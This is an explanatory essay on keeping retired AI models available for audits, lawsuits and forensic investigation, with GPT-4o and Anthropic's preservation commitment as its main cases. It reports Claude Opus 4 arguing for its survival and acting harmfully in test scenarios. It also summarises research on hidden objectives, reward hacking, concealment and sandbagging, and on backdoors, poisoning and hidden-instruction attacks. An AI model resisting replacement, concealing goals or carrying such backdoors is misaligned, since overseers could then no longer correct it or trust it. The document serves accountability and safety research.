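# Preserving retired AI models for accountability, forensics and later investigation

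## What becomes of an AI model when it is retired?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models replace them often. When OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, releases a new model, it usually also sets a date when customers will lose access to an older one. The industry calls this loss of access retirement. Afterwards, people outside the company can seldom tell whether the old model still exists. Most users move on to the replacement, but a court, an auditor or an incident investigator may not be able to, because their questions concern what the old model did and why. Model preservation means keeping retired models in a form that such people could examine or query later. The case for it depends partly on what retirement does to a model, which varies.

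### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had long been the default model. The company was then defending lawsuits over the deaths of users, while Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of devoted users begged its chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep the model. OpenAI (2026) had announced the retirement two weeks earlier, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that nothing would change for the time being in the API, which software developers use to send requests to a model from their own programs.

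Almost ten months later, the API still serves some versions of GPT-4o. In November 2026 OpenAI listed two, dated 6 August and 20 November 2024, as open to requests until 14 January 2027. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the original version of 13 May 2024 was due to close on 23 October 2026. The entry chatgpt-4o-latest, which tracked the version in ChatGPT, had closed on 17 February, four days after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. VentureBeat had reported that this upcoming closure would end all API access to GPT-4o. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January date, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months except in safety and compliance cases. A developer complained about this on OpenAI's forum.

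A model's weights are the learned numbers that, run with the right software, turn an input into an output. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. "GPT-4o" is a product name that has covered several snapshots, so the name alone doesn't identify which one was in use on a particular day. In spring 2025, LatestLY reported, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it had become too "sycophantic", or eager to please. The two snapshots still on the API date from 2024, so neither can be that update. A researcher who queries GPT-4o today to learn how ChatGPT would have answered a distressed user while that update was in use could therefore be testing the wrong model.

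The weights alone do not settle an answer either. Around them runs the serving stack, which is everything else that shapes what the user sees:

- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message
- the sampling settings, which govern how much chance enters the choice of words
- filters, routing, outside tools and the software that runs the model.

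One product name can cover several models. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity and what the user asks for. Two people who asked "GPT-5" the same question may therefore have received answers from models with different weights.

Companies also retire other parts of an AI system, such as settings and stored prompts, on separate schedules. Anthropic's running list of such changes, *Model deprecations*, shows that the API version of 21 October 2026 no longer accepts temperature and two related sampling settings. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for the reusable prompts that developers had stored on its platform. Someone who got an old model running again might still lack the instructions and settings it had run with.

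### Retirement and deletion

Retiring a model ends access to it on a given service, but does not necessarily mean that the developer has deleted the weights. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT once, in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) described the anger of users who had lost it without warning. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*. It did not have to retrieve the model from an archive, because the API was still serving it, and only had to restore a menu option in the consumer apps.

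The second withdrawal was staggered too. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users who reopen an old conversation will still see GPT-4o's replies, but a newer model will write any new ones.

A retired model is stored if its files still exist. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY that OpenAI would keep the model's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. Storing weights this way does not commit anyone to making the model run.

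A model is restorable if somebody can make it run again within a stated time. That takes the weights, a working serving stack, suitable hardware and staff who know how to put them together. For example, a developer might commit to having a given snapshot running within thirty days of a court's request. OpenAI comes near this when it tells developers that they may in some cases be able to arrange "dedicated capacity" after a model's shutdown date. The offer implies that OpenAI can still run at least some models it has closed to the public, though the company doesn't say which ones or how quickly it could run them.

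A model is queryable if it currently responds to prompts. Anyone with an API account can query the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots until 14 January. After that date, outsiders will have to rely on surviving records, such as saved outputs and logs. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum asked for archived outputs, logs and benchmark data from a June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, but had received no reply a month later.

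### How long models stay in service

Jameel Ahmed Siddiqui compiled a census of 22 model retirements at three providers. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, recomputed its figures from the original data file. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months and the mean was 18.72. The intervals ranged from 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 were under 24 months. If an incident comes to light a year after the release of a model with the median lifespan, investigators have between four and five months before access ends.

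The census has limits, most of which Ku and Siddiqui state. It covers only a sample of retirements, even at the three providers. Each interval starts from a published release date, which may not be the day the model became available on every service. Some end dates were only planned. The census gives 16 October 2026 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but Google later moved the date to 20 October. The figures also don't show how long developers kept the weights. They seem sound as a rough guide to how soon outsiders lose access, though recent retirements at Anthropic came sooner than the median. Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, lasted exactly a year, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, until 30 November 2026.

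Access to the same snapshot can end at different times, because several companies may offer it. Anthropic sets the dates for the platforms it operates, while Amazon and Google set their own for the Claude models they run for their cloud customers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 were retired from Anthropic's services on 19 February 2026 but stayed available on Google Cloud for longer, as Ku and Siddiqui note. Microsoft likewise sets its own dates for the OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud service. The table compares the dates Microsoft had scheduled as of June 2026 with OpenAI's own.

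| Snapshot | End of access on OpenAI's API | End of access on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (20 November 2024) | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 (14 April 2025) | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 |
| o3 (16 April 2025) | 11 December 2026 | 16 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 |

Neither service reliably keeps models longer than the other, and some customers keep access longer still. Microsoft plans to serve the same GPT-4.1 snapshot until 14 October 2027 on Azure Government, its cloud for US public bodies, a year after ordinary Azure customers lose it. Companies that have fine-tuned GPT-4o on Azure (trained it further on their own data) can run the resulting model until 1 October 2027. On OpenAI's own API, fine-tuned versions are retired at the same time as their base model. An investigator who hears that a snapshot has been retired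 should therefore ask which service retired it and who else was running it.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, is the fullest public commitment on what happens to models after retirement. The company promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use "moving forward", for at least as long as it exists. It described this as a small, low-cost step that would let it make past models available again.

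Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving its retired models. The first was safety. When Claude Opus 4 faced replacement in fictional test scenarios, it argued for its own survival. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic thinks a less final form of retirement may make such behaviour less likely. The company also wanted to soften the loss for users who value a particular model, and to let researchers keep studying past models and comparing them with newer ones. The last reason, which it called the most speculative, was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

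None of the four reasons concerns evidence for outsiders, and Anthropic did not mention courts, regulators, auditors or people harmed by a model's answers. The research reason comes closest, since a model kept for comparison could also serve an investigator. But a promise meant to reassure users, or a model, only requires the company to keep the files and announce that it has done so. Evidence has to convince people who do not trust the company, and they need more than its announcement.

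For the same reasons, Anthropic also interviews a model about its development and use before retiring it, and keeps the transcript with the weights and its own analysis of the deployment. The analysis could be useful to an investigator, but the interview is weaker evidence. Anthropic concedes in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that the context of an interview can bias a model's responses. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz collects complaints from frequent users of Claude that the models answer Anthropic's staff more guardedly than they answer others.

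People can support archiving retired models without accepting the welfare argument. Mowshowitz quotes Willison, who dismissed model welfare as science fiction but was "100% in favor of archiving model weights".

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process, and Anthropic did more for it than the commitment required. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it open to all paying users of its Claude website, and to API customers on request. It also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, after the model expressed a wish for such an outlet in its retirement interview. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* points out that keeping access open was an exception, since retirement at Anthropic normally ends public access while the weights stay inside the company. Anthropic said it intended to grant API requests for Opus 3 liberally but was not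 committing to do the same for other models. The arrangement shows that a developer can keep a retired model available for queries if it chooses to.

For accountability, the gaps in the commitment matter more than the essays. Anthropic gave nobody outside the company a right to examine or query a preserved model, so access is at its discretion. It also offered no proof that it is keeping the weights. It could, for instance, publish a cryptographic digest of each set of weights, which would change if a single bit of the file changed, or let an independent party inspect the archive. Without such evidence, outsiders have to rely on the company's word. The commitment covers only the weights, not the rest of the serving stack, so Anthropic could honour it in full and still be unable to reproduce how a model behaved in use. The guarantee also lasts only as long as the company does. Mowshowitz criticised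 this limit and suggested arranging for others to take over the weights if the company ceased to exist.

The wording of the commitment is also unclear in smaller ways. Anthropic did not state a threshold for "significant internal use". Read literally, "all publicly released models" includes the first Claude models, which Anthropic retired in November 2024, a year before it made the commitment. The company did not say whether it still had their weights.

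Another objection is that the promise goes too far. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, argues that testing before release misses dangerous capabilities, and that users have kept discovering new abilities in models for months after deployment. If a model already in use turned out to be able to help build biological weapons, keeping its weights would risk theft, or escape with the help of another AI system. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case and, since the case is plausible, should not have made the promise. This is a stronger argument against a commitment without exceptions than against preservation itself. But it exposes a conflict, because investigators would badly want to examine a model that had proved dangerous.

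### Other developers and published weights

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is Altman's post about the hard drive. He referred only to GPT-4, did not say how long it would be kept, and had historians in mind. OpenAI is not known to have said what will happen to GPT-4o's weights, though the pending lawsuits may require the company to keep them whatever its policy. In *Request for Transparency Regarding GPT-4o Deprecation Process*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer called Lify asked whether the company preserves or deletes the weights of a retired model, and called for a published policy and a minimum standard of documentation. "I am not asking for access. I am asking for disclosure," Lify wrote. The thread contains no answer from OpenAI.

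In late 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. This is one close observer's impression, and Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Mistral may have had a policy of its own then or adopted one since.

The developer's policy matters much less when it has published a model's weights, because storage then no longer depends on a single company's promise. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has done the same with its own. OpenAI did so in August 2025 with a model in two sizes, its first such release since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Hosting services retire these models too. Microsoft's schedule listed retirement dates of 13 June 2026 for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 13 August for DeepSeek-R1. But anyone who has downloaded the files and has the hardware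 can keep running them, and neither Microsoft nor the developer can recall the copies.

Publishing a model's weights does not preserve the product that people used. If a firm builds a customer-service chatbot on Llama, the public has Meta's weights but not the firm's fine-tuning, system prompt or filters, and a complaint about the chatbot may depend on those. Developers of the leading closed models are also unlikely to publish their weights, though users have asked them to. A thread on OpenAI's forum, for example, called for the weights of the video model Sora 2 before its shutdown. Mowshowitz, who favours keeping old models accessible, considers this demand unreasonable in Anthropic's case because releasing the weights would give away trade secrets.

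## What can the old model show that logs, documents or a newer model cannot?

Suppose a bank's AI model refuses a loan in March, the developer retires the model in August, and the applicant sues in December. The bank still has its log of the decision and its lending policy from March, and it can query the replacement model. Whether these records and the new model are enough depends on what the applicant needs to prove. Ku and Siddiqui distinguish four kinds of claim about a model's past decision, each needing different evidence.

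| Claim | Question in the loan case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Record integrity | Is this the original log entry from March, unaltered? | The saved record, its date and proof that nobody has changed it |
| Decision basis | Which application data, instructions, policy and model version went into the decision? | An intact record, plus copies of all of these as they stood in March |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have approved the same application from another postcode? | The same model running under comparable conditions, or paired tests saved while it still ran |
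| Stated reasons | Did the model refuse because of "insufficient income", as it wrote? | The saved text, plus measurements of how stable the model's explanations are |

Good records can support claims about integrity and decision basis, because both concern events that took place. If the bank stored a cryptographic digest (or fingerprint) of the log entry, an expert can check years later whether anyone has edited it. If the bank also kept the inputs, instructions and model version, the expert can reconstruct what information the model received. The expert can do all this without the model, though it doesn't show that the information was true.

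No log contains the answer to the counterfactual claim, because nobody submitted the application with a different postcode. Someone has to run the model on the changed input, or have done so before the model disappeared. A bank that swapped postcodes in a sample of applications while the model was in service could produce the results in court long afterwards. But saved tests cover only the changes that somebody thought of at the time. If the applicant's lawyer asks about a gap in employment and nobody tested for it, the records won't contain the answer. Ku and Siddiqui think an auditor should then admit that the question is unanswerable rather than quietly testing the replacement model instead. They add that a successful test shows how the model responds to one particular change, which is not the same as legal causation.

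Models often write a reason alongside a decision, and Siddiqui's data give grounds for caution about treating that reason as testimony in court. Siddiqui ran 50 cases, each calling for approval or refusal, three times on each of four models. The temperature was set to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the choice of words. For the two Llama models, the wording of the reason varied in 40 of the 100 pairings of model and case, and the decision stayed the same in 38 of those 40. For the two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, the wording varied in 24 of 100 pairings, and the decision stayed the same in 22 of those. Some of this variation may be harmless rephrasing, because the comparison counted any difference in the text.

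Ku and Siddiqui advise treating a model's written reason for a decision as output, not as proof of why it made the decision. Giving the reason more weight requires first measuring how stable the model's reasons are, which again takes a running model or saved results from repeated runs. But when rule-based software attaches a code to a decision, such as "over credit limit", an expert can check the code against the program's rules.

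### One incident, three investigators

Some investigators can collect more of this evidence than others. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented incident. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant draws on a system prompt, customers' past interactions and a searchable document store. It can also carry out transactions that pass the firm's policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, corrupted an entry in the document store or hidden instructions in text that the assistant read. A model update or a weakness in the transaction controls could also be the cause.

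The model's provider has white-box access, meaning it holds the weights and training records. It links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples using techniques that estimate which training data contributed to an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this finding as high-confidence, but caution that such techniques are often approximate in large models and give indications rather than automatic proof.

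The advice firm has grey-box access, meaning it holds the deployment logs and settings but not the weights. It compares its records and replays inputs through the parts of the system it controls, and finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured. The firm can therefore describe with medium confidence how the incident unfolded, but it cannot look inside the model for the cause.

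The regulator has only black-box access. It can save transcripts and the version names it was given, and it later learns that the provider has already updated the model. It builds a surrogate model that imitates the original and uses it to show that the harmful behaviour was systematic. It cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the inputs the firm gave it, so it has low confidence in its conclusion.

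In this scenario, the only party that can identify the cause may also be liable for it, and the regulator cannot check that party's account. With a preserved copy of the old snapshot, the regulator could test the assistant with and without the suspect document, then with and without the firm's system prompt. If the assistant still recommended the fraudulent product with both removed, that would suggest the model was the cause. The test would also need the rest of the serving stack, including the document store as it was at the time, and version attestation, which is verifiable, dated proof that the harmful outputs came from that snapshot.

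Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. They adapt the "order of volatility" that investigators of ordinary computers use to decide what to collect first. From the most fleeting to the most lasting, their list runs:

1. memory on the AI chips, which the system may overwrite before it has even finished a request
2. the assembled context, meaning the full text the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents
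3. network traffic and calls to outside tools while they are in transit
4. the working memory of the host computer and of the software that coordinates the assistant
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the document store, which changes as people add and remove files
7. saved records of the assistant's actions, and its accumulated memory
8. the weights, including checkpoints (copies saved during training)
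9. the training data and the record of how the developer produced the model.

Evidence at the top of the list is usually available only if somebody set up logging before the incident. Evidence at the bottom lasts much longer, but it usually stays with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion, because the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the party first harmed to obtain. Weights and training data are valuable, which is probably why developers both store them carefully and keep outsiders away from them.

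For a retired model, the ranking also depends on the developer choosing to keep the weights. Weights can sit on a disk for years, but if a developer deleted them after each retirement, they would move from near the bottom of the list to the top. Outsiders, who never had a copy, might not know about the loss.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

The confidence ratings in the financial case are judgments about an invented incident, but auditing games provide some measurements. In these experiments, researchers plant a fault in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue "reward hacking", exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it, according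 to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only query the model through an API. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts it with a team that succeeded using the weights and the training data.

This is suggestive, but only one team worked under the restricted conditions, and it lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the result which of the two mattered. The distinction is important for preservation, because a developer that archives only weights, as Anthropic has promised to do, would not give a future investigator everything the successful team had.

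Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger version using an AI agent instead of human teams. They built 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations, and trained the variants not to confess. The agent investigated each variant 16 times with each set of tools and could submit up to ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat.

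The best tools were black-box tools, which used only the model's inputs and outputs. One fed the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another had the model write the user's next message, and a third supplied the opening words of the model's own answer. When a second AI model generated many varied prompts for these tools, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity, did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the variants that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than chat alone on variants with tougher training against confession.

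The finding is a reason to keep a retired model in running order rather than only store its files, because an investigator may learn a good deal without examining the weights. But the successful tools needed more access than a chat window allows, so investigators would lose the methods that worked best if a developer restored the model only behind its old consumer interface. The planted behaviours were also narrow, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults that arise more diffusely in training may be harder to find. They cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

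The access an investigator needs also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues measured how well an auditor did at three tasks as they varied access to a model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the program that analyses the answers. More queries and a larger analysis program helped more than seeing the internals when the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. Access to one layer of internal activity accounted for most of the improvement in detecting lies by large language models.

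The remaining task is the most relevant to retired models. The auditor sends a query and must work out whether the developer has reported the model's real answer or swapped in its answer to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for this task. The models were small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to a system like GPT-4o. But it matters for a compromise developers might prefer, in which the company keeps the old model and runs an investigator's questions on it. An investigator who sees only the answers may be unable to tell whether they are genuine. Investigators may not get even this much access. Goyal and colleagues note that when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

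### Tracing a fault to an earlier model

Sometimes it is worth keeping other models besides the one that caused the harm. Developers often use distillation, which means training a new "student" model on text that an older "teacher" model generated. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up traits from its teacher through data unrelated to those traits. They instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too. This effect, which they call subliminal learning, can also pass on harmful dispositions.

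The effect depends on the student and teacher sharing the same starting weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that when they do, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's (explained in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*). Removing every mention of the trait from the data does not prevent this. An investigator who found a political bias in a student could therefore read all its training data and see nothing wrong. The next step would be to test the teacher, which the developer may have retired long before.

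Egan and colleagues have developed a way to discover such a trait without knowing in advance what it is. The method starts from several datasets that one teacher generated for different tasks. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model (the shared starting point) on each dataset, then subtract the base model's weights from the result:

update = fine-tuned weights − base weights

This gives one update per dataset. Because the tasks differ, skills appear strongly in some updates and weakly in others, while a trait that the teacher passes on through everything it writes appears about equally in all of them. Egan and colleagues therefore look for the direction of change that is most consistent across the updates, dividing the average change by how much it varies. When they exaggerate that direction, the model begins to mention the trait in reply to unrelated prompts. They tested this on seven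 new tasks with animal preferences in a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

The subtraction requires the base model, and the dataset comparison requires the teacher or a good stock of its outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues describe another method that needs the earlier model. It compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and identifies the subject of the fine-tuning data better than prompting does. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave behind, lists base models and training checkpoints because they help investigators see what later training changed.

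An investigator may first have to establish whether two models are related. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights. These techniques work best when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. They work poorly on models merged from several parents and on models distilled from a teacher with a different architecture. Most need the weights of both models, so deleting a predecessor makes the link harder to prove.

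It is unclear how often this will matter. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that transfer is substantially weaker between different models, and Egan and colleagues cite two groups who found that a trait can vanish when the system prompt changes between training and testing. The demonstrations also involve traits that researchers planted, not faults that investigators traced through a commercial product line. The case for keeping a predecessor is strongest when a developer has trained one model on another's outputs and both were built from the same base model.

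### Asking the replacement model

When a provider retires a model, it usually recommends a successor, and the easiest way to investigate an old decision would be to put the case to the new model. Siddiqui's 50 cases give an idea of how often the new model might decide differently. Two Llama models and two GPT-OSS models answered the cases on Groq, a hosting company, with the same instructions and answer format. Siddiqui originally compared the models within each family and described each pair as a predecessor and its successor, but later corrected this mistake. OpenAI had released both sizes of GPT-OSS on the same day, and Groq's migration guide recommended moving from Llama to GPT-OSS. Ku therefore re-paired the saved answers to match Groq's recommendations. The table counts a decision as reversed when the second model's most common answer over three runs differed from the first model's.

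| Comparison | Decisions reversed (95% interval) | Cases approved, first model → second |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended: Llama 3.3 70B → GPT-OSS 120B | 19 of 50, or 38% (26–52%) | 23 → 6 |
| Recommended: Llama 3.1 8B → GPT-OSS 20B | 32 of 50, or 64% (50–76%) | 49 → 17 |
| Same family: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 26 of 50, or 52% (39–65%) | 49 → 23 |
| Same family: GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B | 15 of 50, or 30% (19–44%) | 17 → 6 |

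The 64% figure is the less informative of the two replacement results. Llama 3.1 8B approved 49 of the 50 cases, so it barely distinguished between them, and almost any stricter model would have reversed many of its decisions. Ku and Siddiqui give more weight to the 38% figure, which comes from a comparison in which the older model had approved 23 cases and refused 27.

Random variation can't explain a difference of that size. When the same model ran on the same case three times, its decision varied in only 2 of 100 model-case pairings in each family. Three runs per case are too few to measure this variation precisely, but it would have to be many times more frequent to produce 19 reversals in 50.

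Mismatched settings are a more serious problem. The Llama models could write at most 120 tokens (units of text) per answer and had no setting for reasoning effort, while the GPT-OSS models could write 900 and ran with reasoning effort set to low. These differences, rather than the models themselves, may explain some of the reversals. Ku also made the comparison after the data had been collected, using an experiment that Siddiqui had designed for another purpose. Ku and Siddiqui therefore conclude only that nobody should presume that a recommended replacement behaves like the model it replaces.

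A newer model's agreement with the old one can also mislead investigators. GPT-OSS 120B refused 26 of the 27 cases that Llama 3.3 70B had refused. In a lawsuit over a refused application, rerunning the case on the new model would very probably produce another refusal, which would look like independent confirmation. But the new model also refused 18 of the 23 cases that the old one had approved. Because it was stricter, its agreement is weak evidence of whether the original refusal was sound or what would have changed it.

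An investigator with good logs could check for this by running the replacement on many of the old model's recorded cases and measuring how often the two models agree. High agreement would make the replacement a better proxy, but only for cases like those in the logs. It would not show that both models respond alike when someone changes the postcode, which is what the investigator needs a model to test.

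All four models have published weights, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with matched settings even after Groq stops serving them.

### Building a stand-in or recovering the original

A surrogate may come closer to the old model than its commercial successor does, because the investigator trains it to imitate the original's answers. But it has the same weakness that limited the regulator in the financial case. A surrogate that misbehaves tells the investigator something about the pattern of the original's outputs, but not whether the cause lay in the original's weights or its inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the lack of an accepted way to state the uncertainty of such findings among the field's open problems. Building a good imitation also takes many answers from the original, so an investigator who starts after retirement has to rely on whatever outputs somebody saved.

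However, a large archive of a model's outputs may carry traits that are not apparent from reading them. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a teacher model's hidden traits can become easier to recover as the amount of text it generated grows. In principle, an investigator could fine-tune a student model on a retired model's saved outputs and see which traits emerge. The results are noisier when teacher and student come from different model families, so this too would work best with the original base model available. This use is an inference from laboratory work, and it would not replace testing the retired model itself.

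Investigators can sometimes recover the original model. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that rebuilds a model from a memory image, a copy of everything in a computer's working memory at one moment. The tool is meant for devices such as self-driving cars, whose models may keep learning after they leave the factory, so that the manufacturer's stored copy no longer matches the model in a car that crashed. It finds the model's structure in main memory, uses it to locate the weights in the graphics processor's memory, and loads both into a working copy. In tests, the tool recovered all 30 models, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals.

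Oygenblik and colleagues then simulated an attack on models that read traffic signs. They planted backdoors by slipping doctored images into the training data, meant to make the models misread signs that carried a particular mark. The backdoors worked on 56% of marked signs on average, but the rate ranged from about 1% to 99% depending on the model and the mark. A black-box method ran for roughly two days on each model and missed every backdoor. A white-box method, applied to the recovered copies, took about an hour and a half and found them all, with four false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues found the reverse with chatbots, where black-box tools did best. But the faults were very different, because a chatbot that flatters people will do so in many conversations, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until the right mark appears.

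Recovered weights may still not run. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier work, found that many commercial models contain custom code and that the weights are useless without it. Its tool also recovers this code from memory. The tool then searches a library of known open models for the one the developer started from, and patches a copy of that base model until it matches the recovered one. For a drone model, it had to pick out 342 relevant functions from more than 59,000 in the system. The tool identified the correct base for all 21 models tested, including Llama 3, but it could do this only because someone had kept the base models.

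Both tools need a memory image taken while the model is running. An investigator who has seized a car or a drone may be able to make one. For a chatbot on a company's servers, an outsider would need the company's cooperation before the model went out of service. The models in *AI Psychiatry* were also small, with at most about 94 million weights, compared with 70 billion in the larger Llama model that Siddiqui used. Memory forensics can recover a model that nobody stored, but a developer who wants to preserve a model would do better to keep a copy.

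### Disputes that saved conversations can settle

Many disputes about AI concern what a chatbot told somebody, and the conversation itself is the best evidence of that. If a customer claims that an airline's chatbot promised a refund, the parties need an authentic transcript and perhaps the airline's refund policy. If a family alleges that a chatbot encouraged a relative to self-harm, the transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, when, and whether it suggested calling a helpline. Company emails and test reports show what staff knew about the risk better than any model could. In Ku and Siddiqui's categories, these are questions of record integrity and decision basis.

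If a company denies that a conversation took place, its server logs, with a documented chain of custody, would settle the matter far better than the preserved model. Running the model can show that it was capable of such an answer, but not that the user received it.

Investigators can also use records to answer some questions that seem to require the old model. For example, if a lender's model is accused of approving men more often than women, the lender's past decisions may be enough to measure the gap, provided that there are plenty of them and the lender recorded applicants' sex. Goyal and colleagues found that internal access adds relatively little to this kind of estimate. Similarly, a chatbot company that kept millions of conversations could estimate how often its model gave dangerous advice to users in distress, if privacy rules allow the search.

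A transcript is not enough to settle a dispute about what caused an output or what the model would have done in other circumstances. A woman whose loan application failed may want to know whether the model would have approved it had she been a man, which she cannot learn from the average gap between the sexes. A chatbot company might argue in its defence that the user steered the conversation, and that its model would have answered an ordinary request safely. The user's family might respond that a different system prompt, or the previous snapshot, would have prevented the harm. Both sides are making claims about conversations that never took place, and either might want to use the old model to test them.

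## What have investigators learned from old software they could still run?

Investigators have already tested claims like these on simpler programs than today's chatbots. Four examples are a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam, engine software in Volkswagen cars, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and an accounting program that British post offices used in the 1990s. In each case, somebody still had a copy of the software when a dispute arose over what it had done, but some copies proved much more useful than others.

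### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model turned 315 pieces of information about a person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments, into a risk score between 0 and 1. In an average year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some had to send in bank statements, and inspectors searched the homes of others.

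Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021 but kept it while working on an update. Reporters from the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, spent nearly two years obtaining the files. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that their first freedom-of-information request produced the training code, the list of variables and internal evaluations. The city agreed to hand over the trained model in autumn 2022, more than a year after it had stopped using it. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and instead sent charts summarising each variable. The reporters then found that the file with the charts also contained the actual training records, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident.

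With the model and the data, the reporters could run two kinds of test. The first compared the scores of the actual men and women in the data. For the second, a counterfactual test, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, left all other details unchanged, and scored both copies. They did the same for the other variables and repeated the tests on artificial data that resembled the real records.

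In the counterfactual tests, the model flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch, and women 1.25 times as often as men. Younger people scored higher, and age had a larger effect than gender or parenthood. Combinations of traits had the largest effects. When the reporters gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

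The two kinds of test sometimes gave different results, which shows why the reporters needed the model. Women's actual scores were on average only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02, because other characteristics partly offset the effect. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, but the figure fell to 1.09 when the reporters made everyone a parent of one child. Comparing past scores by group alone would therefore have underestimated the effect of gender and overestimated that of parenthood. A statistical adjustment might have come closer, but running the model measured the effects directly.

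Even without the model file, the reporters could have learned that Rotterdam's model predicted fraud poorly. The city's own evaluation had found it only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random, and an outside expert who saw the performance data called it "essentially random guessing". Rotterdam also said it had suspended the model after its own assessments found bias the city couldn't remove. Without the file, the public would have had this general admission of bias but no independent measurement of how much each trait affected the model's predictions.

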